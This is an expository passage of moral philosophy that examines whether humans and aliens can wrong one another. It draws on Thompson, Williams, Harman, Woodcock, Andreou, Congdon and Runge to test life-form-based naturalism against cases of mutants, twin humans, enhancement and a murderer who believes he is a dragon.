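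A person can do wrong without wronging anyone. Someone who lies in answer to an intrusive question may have reason to be ashamed, but he has not wronged the questioner. Thompson finds the same contrast in law. A criminal court's verdict of "guilty" describes one party, the defendant, who may have broken a law that protects rare birds or old buildings. A lawsuit needs two parties, one of whom says that the other has wronged her. "The surgeon has a duty to Sylvia" and "Sylvia has a right against the surgeon" state the same fact, much as "3 is less than 5" and "5 is greater than 3" do.

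Thompson argues that one agent can owe something to another only if both belong to a group whose members typically understand what they owe one another, and understand it in the same terms. This shared understanding can't be an accident. Owing therefore differs from a relation like being less than, since 3 was less than 5 before anyone could count. It is more like chess, where a move can break the rules only in a game between people who play chess or are at least learning it. A baby understands nothing about justice, but people can still wrong it because it belongs to a group whose members normally do.

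One being can belong to several of these groups. Thompson imagines a Roman Empire in which a slave has no standing in any court but can play a board game with his master, and each then has claims on the other under the game's rules. A Greek who cannot sue a Roman under the city's old law can do so under the empire's general law.

### A contract in the Alps

The condition about accidents is the main obstacle to humans and aliens wronging each other. Thompson imagines two peoples, the Lombards and the Schlombards, who live on opposite sides of the Alps and have never had contact. By coincidence, they have the same language, laws and ceremony for sealing a contract, and the Schlombards also call themselves "Lombards". A Lombard and a Schlombard meet on a high pass, agree on a bargain, go through the ceremony and shake hands.

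The Lombard and the Schlombard each think they have a contract, but Thompson thinks there isn't one. The Lombard believes the Schlombard has a duty under Lombard law, which has never applied to him, and the Schlombard makes the same mistake in reverse. The two laws have identical content but are still separate laws. A footnote gives the real example of the Turkish parliament, which adopted the Swiss Civil Code with minor changes in 1926. This gave Turkey a law of its own and did not extend Swiss law to Turkey.

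A law can protect outsiders without giving them claims. If God forbade the Hebrews to kill any reasoning creature, a visiting Martian would be safer among them, but Thompson compares its position to that of a rare bird under a conservation law. A Hebrew who killed the Martian would break God's law but would not wrong the Martian under that law, because nothing in this arrangement gives Martians any tendency to know about it.

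### What could join two strangers

Most people think a just person can wrong a stranger from the other side of the world, so some order of justice must include them both. Thompson considers three traditional accounts of what brings two agents under one order and finds a serious objection to each.

The first is Hume's, that the two share a social practice. People who grow up in the same practice learn to think of one another as having claims, so it is no accident that their thoughts match. But a person outside the practice has no claims of justice on anyone inside it, and only the insiders' benevolence protects him. Thompson thinks Hume forgot that benevolence can permit someone to kill a few stubborn outsiders, out of the deepest sympathy, to bring better customs to all their compatriots. A just person cannot bear to think this, because she sees herself as owing something to each outsider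 too.

On the second account, which Thompson finds in Aristotle, Aquinas and Foot, the two share a life form. Humans characteristically come to see one another as having claims, just as they characteristically grow hands, although in some people something prevents it. This account extends justice to every human being. Thompson is sure that Stalin wronged the blind wandering minstrels of Ukraine when he ordered all of them shot, whatever Soviet law and custom allowed. If the second account is right, this thought is implicitly about human nature, and whoever rejects it has not developed as humans typically do. Observation could not show this, so the account relies on the knowledge from within that Thompson defends elsewhere.

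On the third account, Kant's, the two need to share only practical reason. This includes Martians immediately, but it has to explain why their understanding of justice would match ours. Reason presumably evolved separately on different planets. Some reasoning beings might have no idea of owing anything to anyone, and if others had an idea much like ours, that would be a coincidence. It doesn't help to say that the group consists of all beings who understand *this very relation* of owing, the one between the surgeon and Sylvia. A Martian could use the same words about a relation between Martians, and we would still have no reason to think the two groups were the same.

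Thompson thinks Kant has an answer, though an extraordinary one. On Thompson's reading, a single law is at work in all reasoning beings, much as a Platonic Form is present in many things. If some Martians seem unaware of this law, something must be blocking it in them, and humans should look for the obstacle. Thompson says his only objection to this is a mild naturalism. He objects more sharply to modern Kantians who keep the moral theory but drop the metaphysics. If each agent finds the law in its own reason, with no common source, then humans and Martians are like the two men in the Alps, with two laws that happen to have the same content.

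### Killing a twin

The life-form account has its strangest consequence for twin humans, who are exactly like us but evolved separately. Suppose one of them comes to a human hospital with a broken leg, and a surgeon kills her to save five humans with her organs. She understands a surgeon's duty as well as Sylvia would, and she protests in words that he takes to be his own language. But if two strangers must share a life form to be subject to the same justice, the surgeon does not wrong her, and she would not have wronged him by killing him first.

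Thompson offers several defences and admits that perhaps none is completely satisfying. He thinks the twentieth century established beyond doubt that it is wrong for one human to kill another for a beautiful purpose. Nothing comparable is established about Martians, and people have only intuitions about such science-fiction cases, which are very hard to think about. He adds that shared practices could come to bind different species, though not at their first meeting. Until they share practices, virtues other than justice might protect the aliens.

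The appeal to other virtues is close to the defence he refuses to accept from Hume. Benevolence did not protect the outsiders from the well-meaning reformer, and it might even count in favour of killing one twin to save five humans. The twin needs a virtue that forbids killing her however many people her organs would save, and such a virtue would be hard to distinguish from justice.

Shared practices would help more, but they also lead to odd results. Suppose Ana learns that her neighbour of thirty years came from the twin planet as a baby. The two women have exchanged keys, favours and promises all that time, so custom can bind them, and Ana can still wrong her neighbour by breaking a promise. But Ana's human neighbours also have claims on her that do not depend on custom, and on this view the woman from the twin planet has no such claims. It is hard to believe that Ana could learn this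 just by finding out where her neighbour was born.

Someone might also object that a match could be more than accidental even without a common origin. If cooperation poses the same problem for every species that lives by exchanging help, it is no coincidence that humans and their twins both came to think of one another as having claims. Thompson could answer that the Turkish code's resemblance to the Swiss one is no coincidence either, yet they belong to separate legal systems. He is right about law, because a legal claim has to arise under some particular system. It is less obvious that a moral claim not to be killed has to arise under anything, and much of his puzzle depends on assuming that moral claims are like legal ones in this way.

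### Which side to take

Aliens better than us are harder to judge, in one respect, than indifferent Martians or identical twins. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams uses such aliens to defend people who favour human beings because they are human. Critics call this preference speciesism and think it is a prejudice like racism.

When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking anything else about them. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer think that species alone cannot be a reason for such treatment. In passages that Williams quotes, Singer and Helga Kuhse argue that to decide whether it is wrong to destroy something, we must look at its actual characteristics, such as self-awareness and rationality. Singer is also a utilitarian, and Williams takes him to believe, very roughly, that suffering is the only thing that ultimately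 matters.

Williams replies that "it's a human being" works differently as a reason from "he's white". Once racists had to justify themselves, they said false things about intelligence or character, because the appeal to race alone convinced nobody. People who rescue humans need no such support. They also don't need to believe that humans are important to the universe. Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important, and that humans are important to *us*. He asks why self-awareness should count as a reason if being human does not. The answer may be that people value self-awareness, but they value human beings too.

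Williams then imagines benevolent aliens who have learned from long experience of running peaceful societies that too much loyalty to a species or a culture causes trouble. They propose to rid humans of it painlessly. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams considers the banner an ethical appeal, like an appeal to loyalty among the Basques, and he thinks we already rely on loyalty to our species whenever we help someone because she is human. We have never had to spell out this loyalty, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

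In the last version of the story, the aliens know human history well and conclude that humans are beyond reform, so this part of the universe will never get better until humans are removed. Williams does not say that wise aliens would have to think this. But if they did, a human who recognized only impartial principles might have to agree, and if she hesitated, she could not rule out that her hesitation was just another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left to ask is then "Which side are you on?"

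Critics of speciesism can accept that the question makes sense and still deny that loyalty is a good answer. Williams accepts that people can argue about the value of group loyalty, and that lies and violence have often gone with it. If the burning building were full of Martians who were just as frightened as humans would be and wanted just as much to live, a rescuer who turned back on learning their species would be hard to defend. Williams could say that such concern for other creatures is part of a humane outlook, as he does about animals. But the more weight he gives that concern, the smaller the role of loyalty in deciding whom to help.

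If the Martians wanted the Earth for their own young, loyalty to their species would support them as firmly as loyalty to ours supported us, and neither side could tell the other that it was making a mistake. Williams seems content with this in a fight for survival. He thinks it would be crazy to debate the rights of aliens who came to eat us, and he quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who says of a tiger that attacks him, "I defend against him not my right, but myself." The farmer could sensibly take the same attitude, but he would have to give up his complaint that the Martians have wronged him.

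Humans may have reason to resist being removed even without loyalty to humanity. If the aliens meant to kill everyone, they would be doing to each human what the surgeon does to Sylvia, though for a larger purpose. A Kantian could resist them on principle, and would also defend Martians if humans planned to remove them. Williams does say that shared moral principles would not necessarily favour the collaborators, and his example is most awkward for utilitarians, who judge by the total result. Loyalty matters more in a gentler version, where the aliens merely persuade people to have no more children. They would not be killing or forcing anyone, so someone who still thought that humans should refuse would need a different kind of reason. Attachment to humanity is an obvious one, but the value of future people's lives is another.

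### Owing and being owed

Williams says that the only question about other animals is how humans should treat them, but aliens who could reply would also have a view about how to treat humans. A relativist may still want to say that humans must not harm the aliens, even though the aliens have no duty to spare humans.

Harman's theory allows for this because it permits relativity of standards. Harman (1978) calls a moral demand on an agent ultimate if no further demand explains it, given the agent's situation. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), his kind of relativism allows different agents to be subject to different ultimate demands. Suppose that "Do not harm thinking beings except in self-defence" is an ultimate demand on humans but no demand at all on Martians. Then the crew did nothing wrong when they burned the barn, but the farmer would do wrong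 if he later hurt them out of revenge.

The other views give different answers about two species that have only just met, one of them much stronger.

| View | What humans must do for the visitors | What the visitors must do for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Hume's account of unequal power | Treat them gently, but not as a matter of justice | The same, if they have humane feelings |
| Harman's agreements | Whatever the human agreement requires, which may include sparing them | Nothing, if they care only about themselves |
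| Justice within a life form | Whatever human virtues other than justice require | Whatever their own virtues require |
| Kant's moral law | Respect them as rational beings | Respect humans as rational beings |

Justice within a life form can also be one-way, since a human virtue might forbid harming Martians while no Martian virtue forbids harming humans. But neither this nor Harman's demand shows that humans owe anything *to* the Martians. Thompson would say that such a demand protects them the way a conservation law protects birds. On his account, a baby can have a claim without having duties because other members of its kind normally come to understand claims and duties, but a species that could never understand the claim could not have it.

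Hume's weaker creatures could meet this condition. They can reason and they live among humans, so they could learn a practice of justice that recognized their claims, even if they could never enforce those claims.

Some people will think the condition is too strict. A man who tortures a dog for fun seems to wrong the dog, although no dog understands what he owes it. If he does wrong it, humans might owe things to Harman's visitors too, even if the visitors could never understand this. But that would not show that the crew wronged the farmer. His right against them and their duty to him are a single fact, so he has no right if they have no duty, and they have none if Harman is right about their reasons. To show that the Martians wronged him, someone would have to show that they had a reason to leave his barn alone, even though they reasoned well by the standard of their own kind.

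## Mutants, changed humans and the limits of a life form

The Martian crew could reason well by the standard of their own kind only if there is a fact about which kind they belong to. Species have no sharp boundaries, and over enough generations one can turn into another. So anyone who ties ethics to a life form has to say which individuals have which form, and what happens when the form changes. In *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, Woodcock (2018) argues that neo-Aristotelian naturalists cannot do this consistently. He thinks they have good answers to his cases of mutants and aliens, but that these answers leave them with nothing to say against a murderer who thinks he is a dragon.

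### The first sympathetic human

Suppose that the ancestors of today's humans felt sympathy only for their own relatives, until a woman was born who also felt it for strangers. The rest of her kind did not, so she seems defective by the standard of her life form. Yet her distant descendants count as sound because they have this sympathy. Woodcock points out that every trait of every species raises the same puzzle. Colourful tails must once have been abnormal among peacocks, and alarm calls among meerkats. He finds it hard to believe that the animals with these traits were defective for having them, when the same traits later made their descendants good of their kind.

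Foot holds that a natural-historical judgement is true of a species at a particular time, so she could accept that whether a trait counts as a defect depends on when it appears. Woodcock thinks this sounds wrong when a mutation is clearly beneficial, and that it leaves too little room for moral progress. He recommends that the naturalist revise the description of the life form. For example, a small-winged ancestor of the emu looks stunted if we describe its kind as birds that fly, but its wings are a good use of limited resources once we describe its kind as flightless.

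The umbrella jelly also went from deformed to sound when the expert reclassified it, but only because she had been wrong about what it was. The emu's ancestors did fly, so it is less clear when the description should change. Woodcock's harder example is a vervet monkey that is the first to give a special alarm call for eagles. A louder version of the old call would only help the monkey do better what its kind already does, whereas the eagle call is a new way to survive. The naturalist can't say that whatever helps an animal survive is an improvement, because an animal is supposed to live well *as the kind of thing it is*.

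It does little harm if nobody can say whether the monkey is a poor specimen of an old kind or a good specimen of a new one, but the same uncertainty matters more with the sympathetic woman. If she gave her food to a starving stranger, Foot would have to say that she reasoned well or badly depending on how far her species had evolved, so there might be no definite answer to whether she reasoned well.

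### Aliens who are almost human

Woodcock's aliens are much like humans and reason just as well, so it would be odd if an ethics centred on practical reason did not apply to them. The naturalist could hold that any creature that reasons is subject to the same norms. But Woodcock thinks the view would then be Kant's, with an unnecessary account of species added.

Alternatively, each species has its own norms, and species that live in similar ways probably have similar ones. Woodcock thinks this removes the oddness, although the view also allows for species whose norms are nothing like ours.

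This reply makes it harder to explain why humans should trust their own norms, if those norms depend on the accidents of human evolution. Woodcock cites the philosopher Elijah Millgram's discussion of the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is the A and the 7, but most people choose the A alone or the A and the 4. Nobody concludes that the usual answer is correct *for humans*. A naturalist can agree, since natural-historical judgements are not statistical. But people know from logic, which does not depend on their species, that the usual answer is wrong, and the naturalist denies that justice has a similar basis.

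### A man who says he is a dragon

Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon* (1981), believes he is turning into the dragon in a painting by William Blake. He chooses his victims to witness the change, and tells one of them that he has become "Other and More than a man". He sees nothing wrong in killing them, because he thinks they matter no more than slugs.

Woodcock assumes that an ethical theory should condemn Dolarhyde. A naturalist has to do so by showing that Dolarhyde reasons badly by the standard of his life form. Dolarhyde will answer that he is a red dragon, and that red dragons kill humans much as lions kill hyenas. This is a different objection from the rational wolf's, which asked why its species should matter to it, because Dolarhyde denies that he is human at all.

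Woodcock thinks the naturalist can no longer reply that Dolarhyde has human genes and a human body. The naturalist answered the mutant case by saying that biological facts do not determine the norms, and that people rely partly on their own values in describing their life form. If so, it is unclear what stops Dolarhyde from describing a new one. Woodcock adds the less extreme case of a habitual liar who considers herself a good specimen of the "shmumans", a species he invents, modelled on Enoch's shmagents.

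The three cases together form what Woodcock calls a trilemma, because whatever the naturalist says about membership seems to have an unwelcome result.

| What decides whose norms apply | The case that causes trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological facts about the species | Mutants | The first bearers of good traits are defective. |
| The ability to reason | Aliens | The view becomes Kant's. |
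| How people interpret their own life form | Dolarhyde | A murderer can interpret himself out of human ethics. |

Woodcock expects naturalists to reply that facts about the species constrain how people can describe themselves. Two of Foot's defenders, Daniel Groll and Micah Lott, say that learning about a life form takes fieldwork. Eckert (2025) likewise argues that an Aristotelian ethics needs a consistent philosophy of nature to count as naturalistic, and that Foot was trying to provide one. Woodcock complains that naturalists stress observation when they discuss Dolarhyde but play it down when they discuss mutants, and he compares arguing with them to a game of whack-a-mole.

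The reply is better than he allows, because deciding which life form someone bears is different from deciding how bearers of that form live well. A naturalist can let biologists say who is human while denying that they know what is good in a human. Thompson links the bearers of a life form by descent, and Dolarhyde is descended from humans. Thompson's comparison with "I" also supports the reply. A man who believes he is Napoleon still refers to himself, not Napoleon, when he thinks "I am cold". Similarly, when Dolarhyde thinks about what his kind has reason to do, he is thinking about humans, although he believes he is thinking about dragons.

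Runge (2024) argues in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism as a Metaethical Route to Virtue-Ethical Longtermism* that a description of a life form must include reproduction and must not describe a way of living that would lead the species to die out. It cannot be true, for example, that a pair of mute swans characteristically lays one egg in a lifetime. If every pair did so and every egg survived, 1,024 swans would dwindle to one in ten generations. The red dragon, which has no parents or young of its own kind, fails this test. A community of shmumans who lied whenever it suited them might pass it if they raised enough children, so the naturalist would still need to say that they are humans by descent.

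However, relying on descent makes the mutants harder to explain. The sympathetic woman also had parents of the old kind, so by descent alone she has the old life form. The naturalist can therefore explain why Dolarhyde is human but still has to explain when a line of descendants acquires a new life form.

Woodcock mentions one other solution, which is to accept that human norms bind only those who identify as human. He doubts that Foot would accept this, because she wanted to be able to tell a Nazi that he was wrong, and on this view human norms would not bind a Nazi who didn't identify as human.

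### More than one sound human type

Even if it is clear who is human, there may be more than one sound way to be human. *Getting On in a Varied World* (Andreou 2006) begins with animals. The geometric moth hatches two broods of caterpillars a year, which develop into different types, neither a defective version of the other. Spring caterpillars eat the oak's hanging flowers and come to look like them, while summer caterpillars eat leaves and come to look like twigs. What a caterpillar eats in its first three days determines how it develops.

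Andreou then imagines "shumans", a species of two-legged mammals, some of whom grow up just and others unjust. Early experience prompts each of them to develop in whichever way suits its circumstances, and the species depends on this flexibility. If humans are like this, Foot's argument fails, because human life might depend on injustice as well as justice. Andreou compares Foot's oversight to that of Aristotle, who recognized only one sound physical type of human and concluded that women were defective men.

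A single individual may also be a mixed type. A mother bird may bravely drive a predator from her nest and then do nothing while her eldest chick kills the youngest. The biologist David Lack's studies of robins and other birds suggest that this is not a failure, since a mother that tries to rear every chick does not always raise the most. One of Andreou's human examples comes from the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, whose research suggests that natural selection has favoured killing infants of one sex in certain conditions. This may still help some mothers leave more descendants.

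People are inconsistent. Andreou cites an experiment in which 87.5% of people who had just found a dime in a public telephone helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who had not. Andreou also cites the Stanford Prison Experiment, which is weaker evidence because later research found that the experimenters had coached the students who played guards. Andreou argues that nobody has shown mixed humans to be defective, and that the birds give us some reason to think they are not. This argument does not rest only on how often people behave badly, since Foot allows that defects can be common.

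Woodcock reports two related criticisms by Millgram. The first is that variation is a trait of a species, without which it could not evolve, so it belongs in the description of the life form. An accurate natural history might then include the judgement "human beings differ in how much they care about justice". The second, which Millgram calls the "Pollyanna Problem" after the relentlessly cheerful heroine of a children's novel, is that naturalists seem to leave the unattractive parts of human nature out of their description.

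Foot has a reply in cases where the unjust live off the just. Suppose that an honest trader in a village earns 100 coins a year. A cheat earns 120, minus 2 for every 1% of the villagers who cheat, because people grow warier as cheating spreads. Cheats earn more until 10% of the villagers cheat, when both types earn the same and both can persist. But trade would stop without honest traders, whereas it would improve without cheats. Foot could therefore say that honesty has a role in how humans live, and that cheating only has a role in how cheats live.

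This reply doesn't help with infanticide, which doesn't depend on other people refusing to practise it. The naturalist will probably say that a biological function does not show what is good in a human. Jordan accepts that Foot's standard is ultimately not grounded in what is typical of humans, but denies that this is a fatal weakness. But then we can no longer learn much about human goodness from the moths and birds, even when they seem to support Foot.

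If Andreou is right, the boundary Thompson draws between humans and Martians could also separate members of a single family. A just sister and an unjust brother might both be sound, because they grew up in different circumstances. A single rule could still cover both, such as "be just if your early life was safe and ruthless if it was not", but few people would recognize it as a standard of justice.

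### A human nature with a history

Many philosophers have thought that objective moral truths must rest on something that never changes. Congdon calls this the immutability thesis and finds it as early as Sophocles' *Antigone*, whose heroine buries her brother against the king's orders and appeals to laws that live for ever. Critics of morality can also use the thesis. They can argue that if human nature has changed over history, it cannot be the objective basis of ethics.

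Congdon replies that a standard can be objective without being eternal. Whether an owl sees well depends on how owls live now, not on how their ancestors lived or on what anyone wants or thinks. Foot says that promises would matter differently if humans could bind one another's wills by some kind of mind control. Because they can't, they need to be able to rely on promises. That need is a product of history, but nobody can abolish it by disagreeing. For Congdon, ethics can still be universal in the sense that it applies to everyone who shares the life form at the time.

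Naturalists hold that all ethical judgements depend on a life form, and one might object that this is itself an unchanging principle. Congdon answers that it describes the structure of ethical judgements and does not guide action. As a command, it would be as empty as "act as a good member of your kind acts".

John Hacker-Wright tries to find an unchanging core in human nature. He argues that humans must see themselves as agents who act for reasons, and that children can become such agents only if the adults who raise them have some patience, courage and self-control. He concludes that humans will always need certain virtues. Congdon replies that the argument is about *human* agency, which evolved and could change. Hacker-Wright also relies on readers' intuitions about a decent upbringing, and those intuitions come partly from the readers' own upbringing.

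Congdon thinks that people can change their life form by finding words for it. The idea comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who distinguishes describing a thing from articulating it. The microbes that live in the human body did not change when biologists introduced the word "microbiome" for them, but a friendship may change when two friends find the right words for what they mean to each other. The friends can also get the words wrong, for instance by overlooking that one of them is jealous.

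Congdon applies this to the long struggle against the oppression of women. Michele Moody-Adams holds that the moral concepts needed to condemn that oppression have always existed, but that people misunderstood them or failed to act on them. Robert Pippin finds it very implausible that a moral fact lay undiscovered for thousands of years. According to Congdon, terms such as "sexual harassment" name wrongs that existed before the terms did, because those wrongs already deprived women of what humans need. The struggle also changed how people understand love, work and family, and so created new ways for a human life to go well.

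The argument against the immutability thesis is convincing, but the account of articulation is riskier. Congdon says that people articulate their shared humanity rather than discover or invent it, and that calling someone a fellow human is an ethical claim as well as a biological one. Dolarhyde could say that he has articulated himself as a dragon. Congdon can answer that this is a bad articulation, because an articulation must be faithful to what was there before. But people have more often described *others* as less than human, and have sometimes persuaded everyone around them. A naturalist who lets ancestry decide who is human has a firmer answer to such people.

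### Would better humans still be human?

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology suits small groups and cannot cope with dangers such as climate change. They recommend research into biomedical ways of making people more altruistic and just. Suppose parents can have an embryo treated so that the child grows up to care about strangers almost as much as about its own family.

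Someone who ties ethics to a life form may object that the treatment would replace humanity rather than improve it. Human virtues suit beings with human attachments and fears. Loyalty, for example, matters among people who love a few others far more than the rest. If the treatment removed that preference from everyone, they would become another kind of being with its own standards, and calling them better humans would make no more sense than calling a hawk a better owl. Nicholas Agar argues similarly against radical enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010), on the grounds that what members of one species rightly value may have no value for another.

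The argument moves too quickly from a changed trait to a changed life form. Giving ordinary sympathy to someone who had none would be more like correcting short sight than changing their life form. The treated child is a stronger case, but it differs from the first sympathetic human only in that somebody planned the mutation. The child is human by descent, so its concern for strangers may be an improvement or a defect by the human standard. It might well be a defect if, as a parent, the child gave its own children's dinner to hungrier strangers.

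If a whole population of treated people did come to have a new life form, there would be no common standard by which the new beings were better or worse than humans, so the argument would also prove less than its supporters want. Humans could still judge by their own standard that they should not bring about such a change. A Kantian would see only a change of circumstances, since both kinds of being would be under the same law.

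How the change comes about also matters. If people come to care more about strangers by thinking and arguing about what strangers need, each step has to make sense to them. The treatment, by Congdon's distinction, would change people more as a drug changes the microbiome than as finding the right words changes a friendship. The result might be good, but it would not be something humans had come to understand about themselves.

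### Two deer with the same life

If descent determines which life form a being has, two beings can be alike in everything but ancestry and still fall under different standards. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. For example, whether a pattern of dots is symmetrical supervenes on where the dots are. As Freiman explains the Aristotelian view, moral facts supervene on natural facts, so they cannot differ between worlds in which the relevant natural facts are the same. This leaves open whether ancestry is one of the relevant facts.

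Runge has proposed changes to neo-Aristotelian naturalism to allow for evolving life forms and more fine-grained evaluations. In other work published in 2024, he argues that ethical facts should supervene on a being's own natural properties together with everything in its surroundings that affects it. Thompson rejects this. He imagines two plant species, one from the Arctic and one from Brazil, whose seeds happen to be physically identical, and he thinks we should still describe the seeds quite differently. He also imagines that lightning strikes a swamp and produces an exact physical copy of himself. He thinks this creature would have no life form, so there would be no basis for saying, for instance, that it was walking.

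Runge's main example is a group of deer trapped in a thicket of thorns, where they have enough food and predators cannot reach them. They are slow, which Foot considers a defect in a deer, even in one that lives safely in a zoo. Then a very fast predator reaches the surrounding forest and kills every deer outside the thicket. Centuries later, naturalists find the deer in the thicket and describe a species that survives by hiding, in which slowness is no defect. One of these later deer could live the same life as one of the first deer in the thicket, with the same genes and the same encounters. Yet only the earlier deer would be defective, and the difference would be due to deaths in the forest that neither deer could have noticed.

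A defender of Thompson can say that history often matters in this way. A banknote and a perfect forgery may differ only in where they came from. But people decided that the origin of banknotes should matter, whereas it is hard to see how distant deaths could affect whether a deer is doing well. The deer example is especially awkward for Foot, who thinks natural goodness is systematically connected to what benefits the individual.

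Hursthouse is willing to reclassify animals as a subspecies if they have adapted well to an environment that was hostile to the original species. Runge would go further and stop using the species as the standard. A deer might live well in the thicket and later, after becoming faster, in the forest, and it would be strange to say the deer had changed subspecies. He proposes to judge an animal by whether its dispositions reliably bring it what it needs in a stable environment.

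On this proposal, Ana's neighbour from the twin planet would no longer fall under different standards just because of where she was born. Ethics would depend on a way of living that members of different species could share, which is closer to the cultural reading of Wittgenstein's "form of life" than to Thompson's "life form". But the deceitful shmumans would be harder to criticize, because the naturalist could no longer appeal to their human ancestry. If their way of living were stable and gave them what they needed, it would seem to have its own standard.

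Foot worried about a similar case in her unpublished notebooks. She imagined Martians who become so nervous at the thought of the distant future that they never think about it. A human who goes on smoking after learning that it will ruin her health decades later is irrational, but Foot suggested that these Martians would not be. In an entry from May 2006, she considered a Martian born with a human-like calm, who can think about his future and would probably live longer if he gave up smoking. If reasons depend on the species, he seems to have no more reason to stop than the others. Runge reports that Foot found no clear solution. It is hard to believe that a longer life gives this Martian no reason to stop just because other Martians can't bear to think about it. But if he does have a reason, it depends on his own ability to think about the future, which the rest of his kind lack.
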